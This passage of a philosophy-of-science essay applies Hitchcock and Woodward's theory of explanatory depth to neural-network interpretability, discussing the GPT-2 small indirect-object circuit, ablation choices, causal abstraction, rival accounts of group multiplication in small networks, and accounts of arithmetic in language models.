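Woodward's answer means that he can no longer say that a high-level explanation is deeper than a detailed one that covers the same dependence, and he is willing to accept this. Nobody has ever seen an explanation of financial markets in terms of particle physics, so he doubts that we have trustworthy intuitions about whether it would be better than an economist's. He also expects that neurobiological variables often affect behaviour even when we hold the psychological ones fixed, so an explanation that includes both would be better than a purely psychological one.

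But if we compare "red or not red" with a complete list of shades, "red" still seems better. Blanchard, who is not convinced that Woodward should have dropped the second condition, calls "red" the more elegant and parsimonious explanation. That seems right, but economy is best regarded as a virtue separate from depth, as accuracy is. If a grower replaces a long table of plant heights with a short formula that gives the same heights, her explanation becomes easier to use, but she learns nothing more about what the plant's height depends on.

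## How the concepts apply to circuits in a neural network

Researchers can pause a neural network partway through a calculation, overwrite any number in it and let the calculation continue. They can repeat this as often as they like without disturbing anything else, which nobody can do with a plant or an economy. Hitchcock and Woodward's account should therefore be easier to apply to neural networks than to almost anything else.

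Many researchers use such experiments to look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that together produce one behaviour. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is tiny by present standards, but researchers were still testing new methods on it in 2026.

### Heads, activations and patching

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Twelve layers update these lists in turn. The network then gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. A higher logit means a higher probability.

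Each layer contains 12 *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. For a given token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then adds information from the tokens it attends to. An *activation* is any number or list of numbers that the network calculates while processing a text, such as the output of one head at one token. Activations differ from text to text, while the weights stay the same.

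In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of cases.

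The main tool in this research is *activation patching*. We run the network on two sentences and replace an activation in the first run with its value from the second. If the logits change, the activation made a difference. Wang and colleagues mostly used a version that replaces the activation only along chosen connections, to see which heads act directly on which. A related technique, *ablation*, removes a head's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average.

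With these tools they found a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 heads. Leaving out some supporting heads, it works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, *inhibition heads* pick up this information and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

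Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit. The average logit difference fell by only 0.46, to 87 percent of its original value.

### What plays each role

| Concept | In this example |
|---|---|
| Explanandum variable | The logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one |
| Explanans variables | The activations of the heads in the circuit |
| Explanatory generalization | The circuit account, which says how the heads affect one another and the output |
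| Intervention | Overwriting an activation during the calculation |
| Background conditions | The sentence template, the rest of the network, any further training |

Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's conditions on interventions better than most laboratory experiments do. The software alone determines the new value, and the change can affect the output only through the calculations that follow.

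The circuit account also meets the threshold. The heads that detect the repetition could pass on either the name "John" or the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched these heads with activations from sentences that differed in where the repeated name first occurred. The logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the inhibition heads. Activations from sentences with different names in the same places produced less than 8 percent of that fall. So these heads mainly pass on the position, and changing it changes the output as the account implies.

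Wang and colleagues used another test that measures, in effect, part of the circuit's range of invariance. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole network M, and compared the average logit differences F:

> error = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

Removing a set of heads K from the whole network shows what actually happens without K, and removing K from the circuit shows what the circuit account predicts. The difference between the two results is the account's error. It was small when K was chosen at random or contained all the heads of one kind. But a search for the worst sets found errors of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Removing those sets falls outside the circuit's range of invariance at any sensible tolerance for error.

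When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads started to copy the right name. These backup heads compensated for the loss, like the thermostat that kept a room at 20°C. Wang and colleagues included eight of them in the circuit. An account without the backup heads would wrongly imply that the network cannot do the task without its name movers.

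### Changing the sentences

All the sentences so far came from 15 templates in which the wrong name occurs twice and the right name once. Wang and colleagues also added a sentence about Mary before John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The network then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23 percent of cases, up from less than 1 percent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

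In their account, the circuit carries out a simple algorithm: it lists the names so far, deletes any that occur more than once, and outputs the one that is left. If both names occur twice, the algorithm leaves no name to output. The network still preferred the right name in about three quarters of these cases, so the algorithm does not describe how the network handles these sentences.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on 200 sentences of each kind. The table shows average logit differences. The last column is for an extended circuit, which is the same as the original for ordinary sentences.

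| Mentions of each name | Whole network | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once (ordinary) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With three mentions of Mary, the original circuit favours the right name much more strongly than the network does, so it is a poor account of the network. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In ordinary sentences, only the second "John" affects the duplicate token heads, so the circuit includes only the paths to them from that token. Testing the circuit on the new sentences therefore ablates the path from the second "Mary", so the heads can respond only to "John" and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the whole network, one of the inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the repeated "Mary"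 and the repeated "John".

The extended circuit restores the missing paths by adding 10 connections to the original 110 for each extra mention of Mary. It adds no new heads. For sentences that mention each name twice, this only reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.50. The improvement is much clearer when we compare changes in the logit difference, as we did for the pressure of warm nitrogen. When the mentions of Mary increase from one to three, the network's logit difference falls by 2.26. The extended circuit's falls by 2.15, while the original circuit's rises slightly.

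Hitchcock and Woodward consider this kind of gain the most fundamental. The number of times Mary occurs was a background condition for the original circuit, and the extended circuit includes it as a variable. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, since the network uses the same 26 heads for all three kinds of sentence. That is a fair description of the heads, but the original account of what they respond to failed when Mary occurred twice.

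In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) give more reason to doubt that one circuit covers the whole task. They wrote seven kinds of sentence for the task, including some with three people, some in the passive and some with "Person X" in place of a name. For each kind, they used an automatic method to find a separate circuit from 600 sentences, keeping the 5 percent of connections that mattered most. They then tested each circuit on 200 sentences of another kind. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other kind's own circuit by more than chance could explain.

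They compared circuits for seven pairs of sentence kinds in GPT-2 small. There was no pair in which both circuits worked for both kinds. In six pairs, one circuit worked for both kinds and the other only for its own, so for those sentences, one range contains the other. In the seventh pair, each circuit worked only for its own kind. In two models with about 60 times as many weights, both circuits worked for both kinds in only 3 of 14 pairs.

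In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. One name mover, head 9.9, appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. If the right name comes second, other heads mark it as the second item of a pair. If it comes first, the signals reflect more general features of the sentence's structure, such as repetition. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive rather than conclusive.

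The claim that head 9.9 copies the name it attends to is therefore more stable than any claim about what directs its attention to that name. This fits Woodward's view that the later links in a causal chain usually hold in more circumstances than the whole chain does. Different parts of one circuit account can have different ranges of invariance, so a single score for the whole circuit can be misleading.

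An average over many sentences can also hide the cases where an account fails. A case study in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, using 60,000 sentences, including 640 for which the model chose the wrong name. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 98.9 percent of these sentences, even though it explained none of the model's errors.

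### Wider coverage without greater depth

We can easily make a circuit cover more texts without making it a better explanation. Rai and colleagues mixed equal parts of two tasks, finding the indirect object and continuing a repeated list of names. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the whole network and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated network. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from the mixture scored 0.63 on each task, about as well as the circuit found for that task alone. But the circuit for repeated lists scored −0.47 on indirect objects, and the circuit for indirect objects scored 0.24 on repeated lists, so the two tasks seem to rely on different mechanisms.

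About 70 percent of the connections in the mixed circuit came from only one of the two separate circuits. The mixed circuit is therefore much like the conjunction of Galileo's law and the Boyle-Charles law. It covers both tasks, but combining them does not help us understand either one better. However, Rai and colleagues did not find this effect in two of the nine pairs they tested in larger models with a cruder method.

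An explanation also covers more when the same mechanism is found in other networks. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models on the indirect-object task: three sizes of GPT-2, plus LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the researchers isolated a "core", a set of directions in the activations that carries the information about the right name. They then looked for similarities between the cores beyond those explained by the task and the template. The leading correlation between two models averaged 0.65, compared with 0.29 when they shuffled the sentences.

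As with the neural circuits N1 and N2, this gives the account of the mechanism greater scope but does not by itself deepen our explanation of what GPT-2 small does with a sentence about Mary and John. We could use a shared core as evidence that the mechanism does not depend on the details of one network, but experiments on GPT-2 small can establish its range directly and require few resources.

If we continue to train GPT-2 small on new texts, its weights change, but it is still the same network. An account of a circuit that held both before and after this training would be invariant under a change in background conditions. If we instead train a new network from scratch and find the same circuit in it, we have found another system to which the account applies, like a second spring that obeys the same version of Hooke's law.

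### What to put in place of an activation

Ablating a head means replacing its output. *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero, *mean ablation* with its average over many texts, and *resampling* with its value for another text, chosen at random. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same head. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's output X is 8 for half of all sentences and 12 for the other half, and that the logit difference is Y = |X − 10|, so Y is 2 for every sentence.

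| Type of ablation | X becomes | Y becomes | What the head seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | It weakens the behaviour |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | It produces the whole behaviour |
| Resampling | 8 or 12 | 2 | Nothing |

The values of Y in all three rows are correct and follow from a single generalization. Each is the answer to a different what-if question, and they seem to conflict only if we describe every row as "removing the head". Whether the head is present or removed is too coarse a variable, like the total amount of water a plant receives over a season, because we can remove the head in several ways and Y depends on which one we choose. As with the plant, the remedy is to use a finer variable, which here is the head's output.

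The same problem arises in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output, so they used averages instead. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

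Even with this choice, the results depended on the method. The original circuit did too well on sentences that mention Mary repeatedly because researchers had replaced the signals from the extra mentions with averages. Nainani and colleagues describe this success as a by-product of the ablation, not something the network does. To interpret a claim that a circuit is "faithful" to the network, we therefore need to know what replaced the signals from outside the circuit.

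### Matching a network to an algorithm

The three-step algorithm has its own variables, such as which name occurs twice. *Causal abstraction* makes precise the claim that a network carries out an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on the activations has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the variables.

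*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple algorithm for identifying indirect objects. Its one inner variable records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. To test a map, we replace the part of an activation that the map assigns to this variable with the corresponding part from another sentence. If the variable has different values in the two sentences, the network should switch to the other name. The map's accuracy is the share of tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

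Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate a list of activations but cannot bend or fold the space they lie in. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. Two of the assumptions show why:

- The network's activations differ for every possible input. The map can therefore work like a table that looks up which input the network received and assigns whatever value the algorithm would have.
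- For each possible output, some activation produces it. When we change a variable, the inverse of the map can therefore select an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires.

The other assumptions are that there are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers, that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

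Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible enough non-linear map, the algorithm matched even untrained networks, whose weights were random, with 100 percent accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model. Flexible maps did not always succeed. In a simpler task with a small network, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent, which they attribute to the limited size of the map.

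Hitchcock and Woodward's account handles the untrained networks more easily. Applying a map and then its inverse, with no change in between, restores the original activation, so the network gives its original answer. An untrained network cannot do the task, so this answer often differs from the algorithm's. Hitchcock and Woodward first require that the actual outcome follow from the generalization and the actual values, and in those cases it does not. The accuracy score does not reflect these failures because it counts only cases in which somebody has replaced part of an activation.

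The concepts are harder to apply to trained networks. With a suitable map from an algorithm to the network, the network's output agrees with the algorithm's, and each claim about what would happen under an intervention on the mapped variable is true. But the same holds for many other algorithms with other maps. This resembles the Goodmanized law of falling bodies, which gives the right times only at chosen heights.

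The neighbourhood condition, which excluded the Goodmanized law, might help here. Sutter and colleagues prove the match only for activations that arise from some input, either directly or after other replacements of the same kind, so the network and the algorithm could still disagree on activations between those. Requiring them to agree for all nearby activations would presumably rule out some of the contrived maps, though nobody has proved that it would rule out all of them.

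Another option is to keep the restriction to linear maps. This restriction has to come from evidence about how networks store information, since Hitchcock and Woodward's account does not supply it. Sutter and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks store some information nonlinearly.

### Activations that no text produces

If we require agreement for all nearby activations, we have to consider some that no text would produce. GPT-2 small accepts only texts of limited length, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and these produce finitely many activations. But an experimenter can set an activation to any value, including zero or a million. Should setting an activation to a value that no text produces count as an intervention when we measure an explanation's range?

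The doubt arises because training shaped the network to handle the activations that texts produce. Its response to other activations may be an accident with no bearing on its normal behaviour. In the example with invented numbers, zero ablation and mean ablation both give the head an output it never otherwise has, and they lead to opposite conclusions about what the head does.

These changes count as interventions by Woodward's definition. None of his conditions requires that the new value could have come about naturally, and in 1997 he allowed even physically impossible interventions. Excluding every state that the network cannot reach by itself would also rule out almost all patching experiments. When we patch one head with its activation from another sentence, the head's new output is one that the network does produce, but it now occurs together with other heads' outputs from the original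 sentence, and there may be no text that produces that combination.

Interventions are useful because they produce combinations of states that do not occur naturally. In Woodward's barometer example, a high reading occurs with low pressure only because the investigator has fixed the dial, so a rule against unnatural states would forbid that experiment too.

An account's failure under some interventions matters more than its failure under others. The plant equation explains a plant's height even though it fails at 1000°C. Similarly, failing when a head's output is a thousand times larger than usual is not a serious defect in a circuit account. It is more serious if the account fails close to the activations that texts produce, or under a change that engineers might make to the network.

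The network's history may affect where to draw this line. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads exist because of *dropout*, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. If they are right, GPT-2 small often ran without some of its heads during training, though it never does in ordinary use, and knocking out the name movers would be much less artificial than it seems.

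### The full list of weights

A complete description of GPT-2 small consists of all 124 million weights and the rules for combining them. We can use it to calculate the logit difference for any sentence and after any change to the activations or weights. Its variables include everything inside the network that a circuit account leaves in the background. Its error is always zero, so its range contains the range of every circuit account at every tolerance. By Hitchcock and Woodward's 2003 standard, it seems to be the deepest explanation of anything GPT-2 small does, although it is little more than a copy of the network.

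Woodward later required that someone be able to derive the answers, but this does not help here because an ordinary laptop can run GPT-2 small in well under a second.

Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance helps more. Once we fix the position that the duplicate token heads pass on, the names in the sentence make little difference. An account in terms of position therefore covers a vast number of different activations, and listing them separately would not widen its range. But the circuit keeps only 87 percent of the logit difference, so some of what it leaves out matters. The circuit gives the right average logit difference for ordinary sentences at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1, while the full list of weights gives it even at 0.1.

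We should probably accept that, for questions about particular activations and weights, no circuit account has a wider range than the full list of weights. But we may not be able to use the list to answer every question that a circuit account answers. The argument that more detail always gives more depth assumed that we can rewrite any claim about a coarse variable in terms of fine ones, as we can with red and its shades, but in a neural network we do not know in advance which activations amount to marking "John" as the repeated name.

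Someone who has only the weights can work out what would happen if a particular head output a particular list of numbers. To work out what would happen if the network marked the wrong name as repeated, they first have to know which lists of numbers mark a name as repeated. Wang and colleagues needed many experiments to learn even roughly how GPT-2 small marks repeated names. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the weights alone do not determine which lists these are unless we restrict which maps from activations to variables are acceptable.

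## Ranking rival circuit accounts of one behaviour

Researchers sometimes publish rival accounts of how the same kind of network produces the same behaviour, each supported by experiments. The full list of weights has a wider range of invariance than any of these accounts, but we can't tell from that which of the accounts is deeper.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) addresses the broader question of which of two competing explanations of a neural network we should prefer overall. It proposes a list of explanatory virtues drawn from Bayesian accounts of explanation, accounts based on laws of nature, and the ideas of the historian Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch. According to the paper, current methods often neglect some of these virtues, including simplicity and unification. Hitchcock and Woodward's theory covers only depth, so it cannot replace such a list, but we can apply much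 of it by running experiments.

### A procedure for comparing two accounts

Hitchcock and Woodward do not set out a procedure, but their theory suggests this one:

1. Before looking at any results, fix the explanandum variable, the admissible interventions and the tolerance. Both accounts must face the same interventions.
2. Check the threshold. Each account must give the actual output correctly and hold under at least one testing intervention.
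3. Compare the ranges by containment. If one range contains the other, the account with the wider range is deeper.
4. If neither range contains the other, ask which interventions matter more for the subject being studied.

As an invented example, suppose that a language model reads "The keys to the doors" and prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. The explanandum variable Y is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is 4. One activation, S, carries the number of the subject ("keys"), and another, N, carries the number of the nearest noun ("doors"). For ordinary sentences, both lie between −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The two rival accounts are:

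> Account A: Y = 4S
>
> Account B: Y = 3S + N

Researchers try eight interventions and record what the network does.

| Intervention | S | N | Network's Y | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual) | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2.2 | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 2.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −4.1 | −4 | −4 |
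| 7 | 2 | 1 | 7.9 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 12.0 | 40 | 31 |

Both accounts give the actual value and pass intervention 6, so both reach the threshold. At a tolerance of 1, A holds under interventions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and B holds under interventions 1 through 7. B's range contains A's, so B is deeper and we can stop.

At a tolerance of 0.5, A holds under interventions 1, 6 and 7, and B under the first six. Neither range contains the other, so we have to consider importance. Only A is right about intervention 7, but no ordinary sentence makes S as large as 2. Only B is right about interventions 3 and 5, which correspond to "The key to the doors" and "The keys to the door". B is therefore the deeper account for anyone who studies how the network handles sentences. An engineer who planned to control the network by amplifying S might consider A deeper.

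The smaller tolerance is better here because, at a tolerance of 1, account A counts as holding under intervention 4 even though it implies that Y would stay the same and Y falls by 0.8. We should choose the tolerance before we see which account benefits.

Eight interventions also cannot prove that one full range contains another. They can disprove it, since a single counterexample is enough.

### Three accounts of how a network combines rearrangements

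One real dispute between rival circuit accounts concerns networks small enough for us to check every possible input. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set, subject to a few conditions. The main example here is S5, whose members are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects in a row. We combine two rearrangements by doing one after the other.

Three teams trained networks with a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons, to combine two rearrangements x and y. The network outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. The right answer is xy, the result of applying y and then x. There are only 14,400 pairs, and the rival accounts are explanations of how the trained networks get essentially all of them right.

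Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Its neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(xy).
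3. For each candidate answer z, it calculates the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes z. This sum is largest when z is the right answer.

The network they studied most closely used two representations of S5. The *sign* representation assigns each rearrangement 1 if it takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number. The *standard* representation assigns each one a four-by-four matrix. Together, the two accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits.

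Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, apart from the single numbers of the sign representation. They proposed that each neuron tests whether a particular object could end up in a particular place. Suppose y moves the second object to place 4. The combined rearrangement then moves that object to place 1 only if x moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1. The test therefore depends only on where y puts the object and which place's object x moves to place 1.

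In their example, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one input, depending on the place, and the opposite number for the same place from the other, so the two cancel only when the places match. The neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If it is active, the object does not end up in place 1, and the neuron makes answers that put it elsewhere more likely. The 25 combinations of object and final place are enough to identify any rearrangement. The 24 rearrangements that send the second object to place 4 form a *coset*, which gives this account its name.

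Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons fit together. Their account mainly adds that the neurons in a circuit all use the same set of numbers for the places, and that the weights from each neuron to the output follow from the same geometry as its inputs. They call this the ρ-set account because it involves a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ merely rearrange.

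For the standard representation of S5, their formula reduces, apart from scale, to the following:

> score(z) = constant − Σ max(0, w[x⁻¹(z(j))] − w[y(j)])

The sum runs over the five objects. For each object j, y(j) is the place where y puts it, z(j) is the place where the candidate answer z puts it, and x⁻¹(z(j)) is the place from which x would have moved it to z(j). Each of the five places has a number, given by w.

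Suppose places 1 to 5 have the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x then swaps those in places 2 and 3. For the right answer, x⁻¹(z(j)) and y(j) are the same place for every object, so every difference is zero and there is no penalty. For the candidate "nothing moves", the five differences are 1, −2, 1, 0 and 0. The positive differences add up to 2, so this candidate scores 2 less than the right answer.

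The formula also shows why no wrong candidate can win. Both terms in the differences take the same five values, so the differences always add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one is positive, and the candidate is penalised. We cannot derive this from the representation account, which leaves the neurons' multiplication unexplained, or from the coset account, which allows many choices of numbers that would not work.

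### Which interventions each account gets right

All three teams intervened on their networks, so we can apply the procedure. The explanandum variable is the set of logits for a given pair of inputs. The teams mostly reported averages, so we can use only a coarse tolerance, under which an account holds if it correctly implies whether performance collapses, survives or improves. We inferred the "yes" and "silent" entries in the table from what each account claims. The ranking is a new application of Hitchcock and Woodward's test and does not come from the three papers.

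| Intervention | Result | Representation account | Coset account | ρ-set account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | Accuracy falls to 0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse the signs of both | Accuracy stays at 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Let neurons pass on the absolute value of their input | Loss falls | Silent | Yes | Yes |
| Keep only the part of the output weights that belongs to the two representations | Loss falls by 12% | Yes | Silent | Yes |
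| Replace all weights with the exact values the ρ-set account implies | Loss falls | Silent | Silent | Yes |

The loss measures how little probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.79. The first three results come from Stander and colleagues, who averaged over 128 networks. In their networks, the absolute value reduced the loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The fourth comes from one network that Chughtai and colleagues studied. When they kept only the part of the output weights that counts as noise in their account, the loss rose to 4.80. The last comes from Wu and colleagues and covers only the networks that fit their account.

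The ranges of the representation account and the coset account only partly overlap, because each is right about a result that the other does not cover. The ρ-set account holds in every row, so within this list its range contains both of the others, and it is the deepest of the three.

The formula covers the first three rows because of how each change affects the penalties. Since the differences add up to zero, the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute values. Switching to absolute values therefore doubles every penalty, which makes the network more confident without changing its answer. Reversing both signs turns each difference into its negative, which leaves the penalties unchanged. Reversing one sign gives the right answer a penalty at least as large as any other candidate's, which is why accuracy fell to 0 percent rather than the 0.8 percent expected from guessing.

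However, these results support the accounts less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the group formed by addition modulo 53 has no cosets of the kind the coset account needs, so that account cannot be true of these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
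|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' lookup tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's signal | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add random noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add random noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect is in the same direction in both columns. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they do little to confirm it, because networks that work differently respond similarly. To rank two accounts, we need interventions for which they predict different effects, and a tolerance small enough to detect the difference.

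### What accuracy each account can guarantee

Wu and colleagues also compared the accounts without intervening inside the network. They asked how much of a network's accuracy one could prove using each account.

Their method first builds an idealized network that works exactly as the account describes. For each pair of inputs, a program calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealized network. It then calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 and no logit differs by more than 4. At worst, the right answer's logit is 4 lower in the real network and a rival's is 4 higher, so the right answer still leads by 2. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead is more than twice the limit.

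They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. The guarantee for the coset account was 0 percent for every network. The guarantee for the ρ-set account averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 networks and zero for about half. They do not describe a separate program for the representation account, and say they could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone.

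Running each network on all 14,400 pairs proves that its accuracy is about 100 percent, without any account of how it works. This took 2.2 seconds on average, while the proof from the ρ-set account took 0.75 seconds. The time saved measures how much the account simplifies the network. Like economy in general, this simplification is a virtue separate from depth, and intervention experiments do not measure it.

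In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the proof shows that an account holds under changes of input, within a tolerance set by the right answer's lead. It covers every pair, not just the sample an experimenter would usually test. But it doesn't cover changes to the network's activations, which made up most of the interventions in the first table.

A guarantee of zero also does not show that an account is false. The account may leave too much open, or the program's assumptions may be needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues point out both possibilities for the coset account. Their proofs and the interventions therefore complement each other, because a good guarantee strongly supports an account, while strong evidence against it can come from a failed intervention.

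In 45 of the 100 networks, they found a departure from their own account. Either the neurons did not all use the same numbers for the places, or some of the required neurons were missing. They also found departures in 48 percent of networks for rearrangements of four objects, and in 78 percent for another group of 60 elements. All the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier teams had found in single neurons.

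The earlier descriptions therefore apply to more networks, which gives them greater scope. Chughtai and colleagues also found the signs of their algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups. But scope does not determine which account best explains a particular network. For the 55 networks without a known departure, the ρ-set account is deeper than its rivals. For the other 45, it makes at least one false claim. We would have to run the interventions on those networks to rank the three accounts.

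### Addition in language models

The three accounts of S5 describe the same neurons in the same kind of network. The best-known rival accounts of how language models add are harder to compare because they describe different parts of the calculation.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a neuron or group of neurons that responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as the first number being even. No single neuron identifies the answer, but together they raise the logit of 158 more than that of any other number.

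The study covered four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. A circuit for arithmetic accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the right answers. An automatic method matched 91 percent of these neurons to a heuristic.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that models add by rotation. On their account, a model stores a number a as a position on a straight line and on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. The activations then form a generalized *helix*, which we can describe with nine quantities:

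> a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The model adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. On the circle with 100 steps, the angles for 7 and 8 add up to 54 degrees, the position of 15.

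Both accounts reach the threshold. Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons in one heuristic and tested the model on problems that fit its pattern. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 percent, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. They also switched off neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

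Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, a′ + b, patched in an activation for a different first number, a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. They compared the full activation with two approximations to it, their helix and a general-purpose fit that uses the directions in which the activations vary most. The table shows the largest average rise in any layer.

| Problem | Full activation | Helix | General-purpose fit |
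|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix has 86 percent of the effect of the full activation. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting a helix, it had no such effect, so the result is not due to the shape being flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix has only 66 percent of the full effect and does worse than the general-purpose fit. They conclude that models use the helix to add but may rely on additional structure for other problems.

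### Are the two accounts of addition rivals?

Before we can rank the accounts, we have to fix the explanandum, and the two accounts differ on it. Nikankin and colleagues try to explain all four basic operations, on numbers up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly explain addition of numbers below 100, and they examined GPT-J most closely. They also report that GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently, so their account may fail when the first number changes from 99 to 100. They don't claim to explain the problem 226 − 68.

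The heuristics account's wider coverage does not by itself make it deeper. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, and Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operations as four separate circuits at this level. Covering subtraction and multiplication as well is therefore partly like joining Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law.

The two accounts share an explanandum if we restrict it to sums of numbers below 100 in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, which both teams studied, but their main experiments intervene on different variables. We can use the helix account to work out what would happen if the stored value of a number changed, and the heuristics account to work out which sums the model would do worse on if certain neurons were switched off. On this evidence, neither account's range of invariance contains the other's.

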